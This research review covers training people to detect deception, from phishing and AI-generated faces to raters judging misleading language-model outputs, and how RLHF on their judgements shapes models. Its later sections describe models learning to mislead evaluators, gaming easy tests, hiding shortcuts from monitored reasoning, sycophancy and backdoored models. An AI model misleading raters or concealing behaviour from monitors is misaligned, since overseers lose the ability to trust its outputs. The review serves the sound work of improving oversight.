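Phishing emails impersonate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. They often contain something the recipient can check, such as the true address behind a link, so training should have a good chance of working.

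In 2025, Ho and colleagues reported a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Over eight months, the employees received ten simulated phishing campaigns, and those in the training groups got a lesson when they fell for one. On average, trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained employees. The content of the email mattered far more than training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update a password, but about 31% clicked on a link about a supposed change to the holiday policy.

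Most employees spent less than a minute on the lesson, so the trial mainly tested material that people hardly read. That is still the relevant test for an employer planning to send out a similar lesson. The simulated emails can't show whether the small improvement came from employees getting better at telling phishing emails from real ones, because an employee who had stopped clicking on any links would also have done well.

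A smaller trial had a more encouraging result. In 2009, Kumaraguru and colleagues reported on 515 people at Carnegie Mellon University, some of whom got a short illustrated lesson after clicking on a simulated phishing link. Trained people were still less likely to be fooled 28 days later, and were as willing as before to click on links in legitimate emails, so they had evidently not just become more suspicious.

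### AI-generated faces and text

The largest gains come from training people to spot AI-generated images. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues report that some of the same researchers used a similar course, with labelled examples, to teach people to tell photographs of real faces from AI-generated faces. The course improved discrimination by up to 1.82 standard deviations, about six times their best result with headlines.

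The difference makes sense because generated faces have visible traces of how they were made. For example, they tend to be unusually well proportioned, and someone who has seen enough of them can look for that in a new face. False headlines have no such property in common, so learning that one story about a politician is false doesn't help a person judge whether vaccines contain microchips.

Feedback is also far more useful when the signs of deception are strong than it is with lies, where they are weak. It takes 16 examples to clearly distinguish a sign that is right 75% of the time from guessing, and nearly 300 for one that is right 56% of the time.

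Also in 2025, Gray and colleagues tested a lesson of about five minutes that pointed out rendering errors, such as strange hairlines or the wrong number of teeth. They compared ordinary people with "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces.

| Share of AI-generated faces identified | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 31% | 51% |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% |

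Untrained people did worse than chance because they tended to mistake generated faces for real ones. The lesson helped both groups by a similar amount, so even people who were good with faces benefited from learning which errors to look for. These percentages cover only the fake faces, so part of the rise could come from people becoming more suspicious in general. Suspicion can't explain the gain of 1.82 in the other study, which measured the ability to tell real from fake separately from the tendency to answer "fake".

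The generated faces in Gray's study came from StyleGAN3, software released in 2021. Developers try to remove the kind of error that the lesson taught people to spot, and counting teeth won't help a trainee once generators get the teeth right. A flawless fake might even seem more trustworthy to a trained person, because it has none of the errors they learned to look for. The study is good evidence that people can quickly learn a particular generator's faults, but not that the same lesson would work on pictures from current generators.

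Training helps little when people have little to notice, as with AI-written text. In 2021, Clark and colleagues asked people to tell human writing from the output of GPT-3, then a leading language model. Untrained people did no better than chance. Training with detailed instructions, annotated examples or side-by-side comparisons raised accuracy to 55% at best, and the improvement was not reliable across different kinds of text.

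Feedback worked better in a 2025 experiment by Milička and colleagues. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by the newer model GPT-4o, and asked which was which. People who learned the answer after every pair became more accurate. Growing more suspicious of all texts can't explain this improvement, because every pair contained one text of each kind. Many participants started with mistaken ideas about how machines write. Participants who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

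The studies used different languages, texts and tasks, so the better result with a newer model doesn't mean that machine writing has become easier to recognise. It does suggest that examples have a practical advantage over rules. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues point out that a list of signs goes out of date as false news changes, and that finding new signs and testing a new lesson takes time. A trainer who uses labelled examples can replace them with new ones, if somebody knows the right answers. This is easy for AI-generated faces and text, because the trainer can generate the fakes. For false claims, somebody has to check the facts first, because recognising that a machine wrote a text doesn't show whether the text is true.

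## Can raters be trained to catch misleading model outputs?

Raters can probably learn to catch more misleading outputs, mainly because they can check a model's claims, which people judging whether a stranger on film is lying usually can't do. The evidence is indirect, because the most relevant experiments warned or taught ordinary readers and schoolchildren, and nobody seems to have tested a full course on paid raters.

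### What raters do

A rater reads a question and a language model's answer, then labels or scores the answer, or picks the better of two answers. Developers use these judgements to evaluate or train the model. AI companies seldom publish their full instructions to raters, but in those they have published, they generally ask for helpful, accurate and harmless answers, so catching deception is only a small part of the job.

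Catching misleading model outputs is in some ways easier than judging whether a person is lying. Text has no face or voice, so raters can't be misled by eye contact or apparent nervousness. They can often look up a fact, run a piece of code or open a cited source. Trainers can plant errors in correct answers, so they know the right verdict for every practice example, whereas researchers who study real suspects rarely know the right verdict for every case. Raters also don't have to judge intent, because an output counts as misleading whenever it leaves the reader with a false belief.

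The main difficulty is that a model can write equally well whether or not its claims are true. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. More than half of those who had come across hallucinations said they recognized them by their poor quality, but a well-written false answer lacks that cue.

### A game with an honest and a deceptive chatbot

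In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) turned the lie-detection experiment into a game and ran it for three days at an Italian science festival. The player investigates an incident, such as a hacked email account, by questioning two chatbots. Both run on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and each tries to persuade the player to shut off the other. One has instructions to answer truthfully, while the other may lie whenever it helps. After asking each at most four questions, the player decides which to shut off.

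Players found the deceptive chatbot in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. They did only slightly better than guessing, and about as well as untrained people would do at picking the lie from one human lie and one human truth without asking any questions.

The chatbots' answers contained better clues than the players used:

| Average per answer | Truthful chatbot | Deceptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
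| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers with a hedge, such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Questions put back to the player | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Candussio and colleagues fitted a simple statistical formula to these signs and the use of ellipses. It identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6% of games they had left out of the fitting. Simply picking the chatbot that used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time.

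A course could probably teach these signs, because they are easy to explain and the best of them, answering a question with a question, is easy to count. The players had no training and mostly relied on strategies that didn't help. In 37% of games they accused a chatbot outright, and those players were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the rest. Players who asked about specific facts of the case did no better than others.

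But the signs may not work outside these games, which all used the same model, the same language and one of three stories. Testing the formula on left-out games guards against chance patterns in particular games, but not against patterns specific to GPT-4.1 or its instructions. Cues to human lies have often failed or reversed with new speakers.

A one-sentence instruction may also be enough to remove the signs. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, told three models to give false answers that appeared honest, then added an instruction to sound completely certain and avoid hedging. With that instruction, the models' self-reported readiness to defend their deceptive answers was higher in all nine comparisons. Training a model on raters' judgements could also remove the signs.

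A lesson based on this game could even do harm. An honest model should hedge when the evidence is uncertain and ask a question when a request is unclear. Raters who learned to treat both as signs of deception would mark down good answers.

### What people label as deceptive

Training raters requires a definition of deception that different people apply in the same way. Asad and colleagues had 22 student volunteers complete two tutorials and then label model responses as deceptive or not. The students learned that a response is deceptive if it gives the reader a misleading impression, even when each statement is technically true, for instance because it omits something important. The researchers told them not to infer intent, and not to call a response deceptive just because it was wrong, harmful or biased.

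The students also saw the model's written reasoning, which ordinary users wouldn't see. On-screen instructions told them not to rely on outside knowledge, so they mostly judged whether the answer matched the reasoning and whether it left anything out. This task differs from that of commercial raters who check facts.

The researchers compared the students' majority label for each of 231 responses with the label from another language model used as an automatic monitor. The monitor flagged 89% of the responses that the majority called deceptive and cleared 89% of those it called non-deceptive. This is good agreement, especially since the monitor used a stricter definition that required evidence of deliberate misleading. But majority labels don't record disagreements between individuals, so the comparison can't show how consistent the students were.

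A detailed definition doesn't settle every case. When the monitor and three other language models applied the same long rubric to 600 responses, each pair of models agreed on 70% to 90% of them.

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines two forms of deception in software engineering. In "active deception", the model recognises that a request is impossible but presents it as achievable. In "passive deception", it helps a user mislead somebody else, for example by writing a false test report. Two researchers separately labelled 50 responses of each type and agreed on 92% and 90% of them respectively. Hired raters would probably agree less often than researchers who work on deception.

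The researchers looked for active deception by checking the model's reasoning for evidence that it had noticed the problem. A rater who sees only the answer can recognise that it is misleading, but often can't tell deception from an honest mistake. This is a good reason to ask raters about the answer's effect on the reader instead of the model's intent.

Agreement also depends on how fine the categories are. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), by Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, two people sorted generated texts into true, unverifiable, misleading and false. On the 60 texts they examined independently, their agreement on the four categories was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But they disagreed only about whether a text was true or unverifiable, so they agreed completely on which texts were misleading or false. That agreement rests on very few cases, since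 only eight of the 150 texts in the full audit were misleading, and all eight involved a made-up statistic.

### Experiments that warned or taught readers

The clearest experiment tested a warning rather than a training course. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 American adults 18 answers each from GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. Six were correct, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained blatant ones. In one answer, the subtle version changed "white" to "pale violet hue" and the blatant version changed it to a shade of neon green. For half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

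| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle fabrications rated inaccurate | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Blatant fabrications rated inaccurate | 48.4% | 57.4% |
| Average rating of correct answers (1–5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |

(These percentages count "unsure" as a miss.)

The warning helped people catch more false answers without making them distrust correct ones. General suspicion doesn't easily explain this. If people had become more willing to rate any answer "inaccurate", by enough to produce the first two rows, the share of correct answers rated accurate would also have fallen, from about 72% to about 65%, and the average rating of correct answers should have dropped.

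The warning had less effect on how people used the "like" and "dislike" buttons. People who saw it clicked "dislike" more often on false answers, but clicked "like" just as often as people who didn't. Across both groups, people liked 52% of the answers with subtle fabrications. A developer who counted likes would therefore reward many of the errors that a warning had helped people notice.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with 76 pupils aged 13 to 15 in a French school. The workshop taught how language models work and fail, and gave pupils practice at evaluating answers. Two days later, they and 40 other pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts lacked information the chatbot needed for a good answer.

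When judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, pupils from the workshop distinguished more sharply between answers to good and poor prompts. After using a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for other pupils. They also used fewer of the poor prompts (52% compared with 67%), but their use of good prompts differed little (74% compared with 79%). They scored higher on telling good prompts from poor ones (d′ of 0.53 compared with 0.28), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

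These results are encouraging, but the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The poor answers were mostly vague or incomplete, and those flaws are easier to notice than a confident falsehood. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

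In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), Fan, Ge and colleagues tested a tutorial that teaches people how a model learns by having them play the part of one. They randomly assigned 274 adults to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that promoted a real charity, asked for money without giving a reason, or recommended hotels. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial than after the video, though the margin of error almost includes no effect.

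Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal and the hotel booking, which the researchers considered ethical. People may simply have become harder to persuade. The experiment didn't measure whether people could tell true claims from false ones, so it can't show that the tutorial would help a rater.

There is less evidence on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most participants couldn't tell the style of a very sycophantic chatbot from that of a less sycophantic one. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* (2026) used simulated users instead of people. Simulated users that accounted for the chatbot's sycophancy ended up with false beliefs much less often, but some still did. Real people who have heard of sycophancy may not apply that knowledge as consistently as simulated users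 do.

### Which lessons carry over from lie detection

#### Teach content that raters can check

Training people to judge what a speaker says works better than training them to judge how the speaker looks, and a focus on content should suit raters even better. The amount of detail is one of the better cues to human lies, but it probably won't help raters, because a model can produce any amount of detail about something that never happened.

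Raters need evidence that doesn't come from the model. In the RogueAI game, asking about facts didn't help, probably because both chatbots knew the shared facts and the player had nothing to check their answers against. Raters also have limited time. If an answer makes ten claims and one is false, a rater who checks three at random will find the false one only 30% of the time. A course should therefore teach raters to start with the claims the conclusion depends on.

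Raters who check only the facts in an answer can miss that it has changed the question. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to prove that a program had no defects, which wasn't possible with the available tests. Under pressure, the model redefined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no open blocking defects within the current tests, and concluded that the program passed. The researchers recommend comparing the conclusion with the original request and any limitations stated in the answer, and checking claims and omissions against test results, logs and other records. These checks seem easy to teach, but the researchers didn't test whether teaching them helps.

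#### Give feedback along with the cues

People learn little from feedback on human lies because the cues are so weak. They should learn much more from each example when errors are planted in model outputs, because the trainer can show them exactly which claim is false and how to check it. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), a Czech experiment, found that feedback helped people tell human from machine writing.

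Trainees may learn to recognise only the habits of whoever planted the errors. Someone who practised on the answers from Nahar's experiment might learn to look for odd colours and sensational wording, which a model's ordinary mistakes rarely contain. Practice should therefore include errors from several models and errors that experts found in normal use.

#### Include honest outputs in practice

Lessons that show only signs of lying make people suspicious, and could do the same to raters. One result suggests that practice doesn't need equal numbers of genuine and deceptive examples. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts practised on 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. Their ability to tell them apart (d′) rose by 0.36. Their bias shifted slightly towards answering "AI", by 0.12, which could be due to chance. This is weak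 evidence about raters, though, because visible errors in images are much stronger cues than most signs of a misleading text.

The honest examples used in training should include answers the trainee won't like. One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* described a mistaken theory to the less sycophantic chatbot, which disagreed. The participant held on to the theory and rated the chatbot unreliable. A rater who does this rewards agreement over accuracy, even if they are alert to deception.

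Practice should also vary the share of misleading outputs, because that share differs widely between models and between conditions. In the impossible software tasks, GPT-5.5 answered deceptively 2.5% of the time under normal conditions but 55% under pressure. Raters who expect the same share everywhere will trust some outputs too much and others too little.

#### Don't rely on confidence

A model's confident tone is a poor guide to honesty. Students in a study by Asad and colleagues rated how confident each response sounded on a ten-point scale, and the averages were 7.4 for deceptive responses and 7.9 for the others. Confidence does seem to persuade people, however. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same question, they said in 37 of 47 choices that the answer the model was more willing to defend was more likely to influence them. The paired answers came from different versions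 of a model, so they may have differed in other ways too.

Raters' confidence may also be a poor guide to their accuracy, at least before training. In the Czech experiment, people without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, and feedback largely corrected this. A developer could therefore record raters' confidence and test whether it predicts accuracy before giving confident raters more weight.

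#### Don't pick raters by one short test

People barely differ in their ability to spot human lies, so most high scorers on a short test are lucky. Raters may differ more in their ability to catch misleading model outputs, because a chemist should catch errors about chemistry that other people miss. If so, selecting raters by test score could work, but only if the test is long enough. When accuracies are near 50% and raters' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a test needs about 60 outputs to reach a reliability of 0.70. It needs about 230 if the standard deviation is 5 points, and more than 1,400 if it is 2 points.

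A test of whether training helps raters catch misleading outputs must also include honest ones. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) identified a group of "skeptical judges" who consistently rated texts as fake and machine-generated. Judges like these would appear to be the best raters if every output in the test were misleading.

### Giving raters more to work with

The police trainees who withheld evidence from suspects succeeded because their questions produced a strong cue. Raters who can question a model may be able to do something similar. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users repeated a question in a different tone to see whether the answer changed with the tone. A rater has reason to distrust an answer if its facts depend on what the user seems to want to hear.

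Another option is to ask the model how likely its own answer is to be true. Asad and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, in tasks that didn't ask for false answers. In about 87% of random pairs of one deceptive and one non-deceptive response, the model had given the deceptive one a lower rating. But the method failed with some models that researchers had trained to answer falsely after a hidden trigger, because those models rated their false answers about as highly as their correct ones.

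Material shown alongside an answer can also mislead raters. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI answers, half of which were wrong. They accepted more answers as correct when they could read the model's reasoning or an explanation. The answers they accepted were least often wrong when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. Raters might therefore benefit from routinely seeing the case against an answer, whether or not they take a training course.

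### A trial of a rater course

A convincing trial would randomly assign raters to a real course, a bogus course of the same length, or no training. The bogus course should make raters as suspicious as the real one does. Giving the same feedback in both courses would isolate the value of the cues taught in the real one, while giving feedback only in the real course would test that course as a whole.

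| Stage | Material | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-test | Honest and misleading outputs, without feedback | Whether the groups started out equal |
| Post-test, part 1 | New outputs from the models used in the course | Whether raters learned the material |
| Post-test, part 2 | Outputs from models that the course didn't use | Whether the skill transfers |
| Retest after two months | New outputs from both sets of models | Whether the skill lasts |

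Researchers should report hit and false-alarm rates separately, then calculate d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias). They should tell all raters what share of the outputs is misleading, so that a change in expectations isn't mistaken for a change in skill. They should also let raters look things up, as they could at work, and record how long they take, because a course that doubles accuracy per answer but triples the time may not be worth using.

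Half of the raters should take the pre-test and post-test sets in reverse order, in case one is easier. Long sessions are also a problem, because *Eroding the Truth-Default* found that people became worse at spotting fake news as they judged more of it. Splitting the tests into short sessions and shuffling the outputs would help.

The number of raters depends on the effect that the trial is meant to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect size g at the usual significance level, each group needs about

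n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g²

raters. For g = 0.33, the average effect of lie-detection training, that is about 145 per group, or 435 in all. The benefit over the bogus course may well be smaller, and detecting a g of 0.20 would take about 390 per group.

A trial needs fewer raters if each one judges more outputs. Suppose the course raises accuracy by 4 percentage points and raters' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points. The trial then needs about 145 raters per group if each judges 20 outputs, but about 50 if each judges 100. Neither longer tests nor more raters can make up for using outputs from only one or two models.

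To finish the retest with 145 raters per group, a trial would have to start with about 230, assuming the same dropout rate as among the Canadian parole officers.

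## What happens when a model is trained on the judgements of trained raters?

Training a model on raters' judgements makes it produce more of what the raters approve of. The model should become more accurate if the raters have learned to check facts, but if they have learned to look for signs of deception, it can get the same approval by no longer showing those signs.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters judge a sample of the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The first model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model usually misses the same problems the raters miss, because it learns only from their judgements.

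### When raters only become more suspicious

The calculations in this section and the next are illustrations, not published results. The rates come from experiments on people lying to other people, and the reward for an answer is set to the share of raters who would approve it.

Untrained judges believe 61% of truths and 53% of lies. If raters treated a model's answers the same way, being honest instead of misleading would raise the reward by

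0.61 − 0.53 = 0.08

Suppose a course leaves raters' skill unchanged but makes them lean towards "lie" as strongly as they used to lean towards "truth". They now approve 47% of honest answers and 39% of misleading ones:

0.47 − 0.39 = 0.08

If raters become more suspicious but no more skilled, every answer gets a lower reward, but the gap between honest and misleading answers doesn't grow, so training pushes the model no harder towards honesty. Extreme suspicion would even weaken that push. Raters with the same skill who rejected 86.4% of misleading answers would also reject 81.6% of honest ones, a gap of only 4.8 percentage points. When raters choose the better of two answers, general suspicion has no effect on the choice because it counts equally against both.

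Suspicion could still change the model's behaviour if the model can decline to answer. Suppose "I can't answer that" always earns 0.50. An honest answer used to earn more than that and now earns less, so the model would do better by declining.

The damage is larger when developers use the judgements to evaluate a model. If 5% of answers are misleading, the raters' overall accuracy falls from about 60% to 48%:

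before: 0.05 × 0.47 + 0.95 × 0.61 = 0.60

after: 0.05 × 0.61 + 0.95 × 0.47 = 0.48

The share of answers they reject rises from 39% to 53%, so the model looks much worse although nothing about it has changed.

### When raters learn a sign of deception

Now suppose that the course teaches a sign, and that raters' approval of an answer falls by r if the answer shows it. If the sign appears in a share m of misleading answers and a share h of honest ones, the lesson changes the reward for honesty by

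r × (m − h)

For a sign that appears in 50% of misleading answers and 30% of honest ones, honesty gains 0.2r. But removing the sign from an answer that shows it gains r, five times as much, whether or not the answer is honest. (Half of the misleading answers never showed the sign. Averaged over all of them, hiding it gains 0.5r, which is still two and a half times the gain from honesty.)

The table shows the approval rates if r is 0.30.

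| Type of answer | Approval before the lesson | Approval after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, 30% show the sign | 61% | 52% |
| Misleading, 50% show the sign | 53% | 38% |
| Honest, none show the sign | 61% | 61% |
| Misleading, none show the sign | 53% | 53% |

At first the course seems to work. The gap between how often raters judge honest and misleading answers to be honest grows from 8 to 14 percentage points. Their accuracy on an even mix of the two rises from 54% to 57%, which is close to the gain from an average lie-detection course.

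Training then removes the sign from the model's answers. A misleading answer without it gets 53% approval, slightly more than the average honest answer got just after the lesson. Once no answers show the sign, approval of honest answers is again only 8 points higher than approval of misleading ones, and raters are back to 54% accuracy. Overall approval has risen, so the developer may conclude that the model has become more honest.

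Honest answers without the sign still get the highest reward, so the reward never favours misleading people for its own sake. But a model can probably learn to avoid a phrase much more easily than to get its facts right.

Teaching raters an invalid sign is worse. If the sign appears in 40% of both honest and misleading answers, the lesson adds nothing to the advantage of honest answers, but the model still gains r by dropping the sign. If the sign is more common in honest answers, the lesson reduces their advantage. With the 50% and 30% swapped, the original advantage of 0.08 shrinks by 0.2r and reaches zero when r is 0.40.

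Real training is more complicated than this, partly because it can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows sometimes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could use it to check whether a drop in misleading answers came from the model being more honest or from it hiding the signs of deception.

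### An experiment on winning approval

The best-known test of whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead is two years old and used small models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge what the models produced for 250 questions before and after this training.

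For the reading task, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. One version was trained with a reward model based on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another with a reward model based on general votes for the better chatbot answer. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because they had noticed that people typically tested a program with two or three simple cases.

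The evaluators were 10 students who knew the programming language and 35 freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering. They had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They had practised with the interface but hadn't taken a course on misleading answers.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | Evaluators' errors, before | Evaluators' errors, after |
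|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more correct than before. In the first case, evaluators judged the trained model's outputs wrongly more than half the time. Carelessness doesn't explain these errors, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

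Some of the changes look very much like hiding signs that evaluators looked for. Evaluators often began by searching a program for code that would crash on unusual input, and the trained model wrote less of that code. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs could pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

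### The challenge to that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious problems with this work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model didn't have the information it needed to answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding good.

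When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the reading task with the general reward model, they first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy slipped. The trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

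The original result had other causes besides lack of information. With the new model and the old, shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions. This limit may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

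Wen's team defended the missing information as part of a realistic design, since human judges often don't have all the facts. They also pointed to an earlier study whose judges hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other aids, and that the 2024 paper doesn't mention the cuts.

The criticism is convincing but limited. A developer who noticed that a model didn't have access to the text it was answering questions about would fix that, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training makes models misleading. But Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, in which people who had the passage in front of them approved more wrong answers after the model was trained.

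A reward model without access to the story is like a rater who judges by style, and training on its scores produced persuasive answers. When the reward model had access to the story, its scores rewarded correct answers. Wen and colleagues found a similar result in an extra test, where models trained directly on correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

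Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

### A penalty that taught silence

In a more recent case, a model stopped showing a sign under direct pressure. Google trains models on tasks that they can sometimes "solve" with a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

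During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning might therefore have thought, wrongly, that the penalty had worked.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number of shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the penalty seems to have changed what the model wrote much more than what it did.

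In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. That makes the penalty the likely cause, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. The run with the penalty was not part of any model that Google released.

No human raters were involved, but human raters could easily apply the same pressure. If a developer rewarded a model based on verdicts from people who had read its reasoning, as Asad's student volunteers had, the model could improve its score by leaving incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning.

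### Honest answers that sound unsure

Hedging is a good test of the argument, because raters already seem to penalise it and a model sometimes has to hedge to be honest. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined answers that raters had chosen or rejected, and found that raters disliked hedging. They also did not favour emphatic words such as "definitely", which were slightly more common in the rejected answers. A reward model trained on such choices scored plain statements 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones lower still.

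The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. A correction to the reward models reduced the problem in every one tested. Better training for raters wouldn't remove all such biases, because some come from the reward models, which can exaggerate people's preferences or add new ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did.

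A course could easily make the bias against hedging worse. In the RogueAI game, the deceptive chatbot hedged in 29.8% of its answers and the truthful one in 16.6%. If a course taught raters that hedging is a sign of deception, then by the formula above a model would gain 0.13r by being honest and r, nearly eight times as much, by dropping its hedges.

Dropping a hedge can also mislead readers. If a model is 70% sure of something and states it as fact, readers will be left with a confident false belief 30% of the time, so a lesson meant to help raters catch misleading answers would have led the model to give more of them.

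Checking facts doesn't solve this on its own. Suppose raters give 1 for a plain correct answer and 0 for a plain wrong one. They take off a for hedging a correct answer, and give b for a wrong answer that at least admitted doubt. A model that is right with probability p earns more by hedging only if

p < b / (a + b)

If wrong answers get no credit even when they are hedged (b = 0), hedging never raises the model's expected score. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, hedging raises it whenever the model is less than 75% sure. Raters therefore need a way to check answers and instructions to give some credit to wrong answers that admit doubt.

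### Rewarding accuracy instead of appearances

The most promising solution is to have raters reward what they have verified. Suppose raters who look things up approve 90% of honest answers and 30% of misleading ones. An honest answer then earns 0.60 more reward on average than a misleading one, instead of 0.08 more, and changing the style of an answer earns nothing unless it also affects the raters' verdict.

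However, raters can miss errors when they check only some of an answer's claims. If they check three of ten claims at random, an entirely correct answer has an advantage of only 0.30 over one with a single false claim. If they always check the same kinds of claims and the model's errors shift to other kinds, the advantage falls to zero. The programs that passed evaluators' simple tests are an example. Raters should therefore check a few claims at random as well as those that matter most to the conclusion.

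All this takes time, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that hurried raters may fall back on superficial features. It recommends realistic time limits, pay that doesn't punish careful work, and an "unsure" option that raters can use without penalty. That option seems especially useful after a course, because trained raters who can't verify an answer would otherwise have to rely on the signs they learned.

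Developers can also train AI systems to do the checking, but these systems can learn bad habits too. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. With simple rewards, it learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations worked better, but the researchers also had to include harmless models in the training to keep false alarms rare, much as human trainees need honest examples.

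Some evidence suggests that rewards can make a model more truthful in general. According to Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien got similar results with one open model but much weaker ones with others. Their work is a reason to doubt that models always learn only to look good, but it doesn't show what would happen if human raters gave the rewards.

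### Renewing the course or keeping it separate

A developer could update the course whenever a sign stops working, most easily by replacing the labelled examples it uses. But each update requires new outputs that someone has already found misleading, and people will find the obvious cases first. If the developer can check enough outputs to discover new signs, it may do better to use the verdicts from those checks as the reward.

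Another option is to use trained raters' judgements only for evaluation. Training then doesn't reward the model for hiding the signs of deception that the raters look for, so those signs should stay informative for longer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes a related argument that if developers reward only the final output, a model's reasoning may still reveal things the model has learned to keep out of its output, such as an intention to misbehave.

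If the developer keeps the judgements separate, it can't use some of its most carefully made ones to improve the model. It could compromise by training on verdicts that raters have verified and holding back those based on signs.

Even evaluation creates some pressure if developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally honest versions on 400 answers each, and raters flag 5% of answers on average. By luck alone, raters will flag only about 3% of answers from the version with the fewest flags. If the versions also differ in how well they hide the signs of deception, the developer will tend to pick one that hides them well. A second test with new questions and different raters would correct for the luck, but it would detect the hiding only if those raters checked facts or knew other signs.
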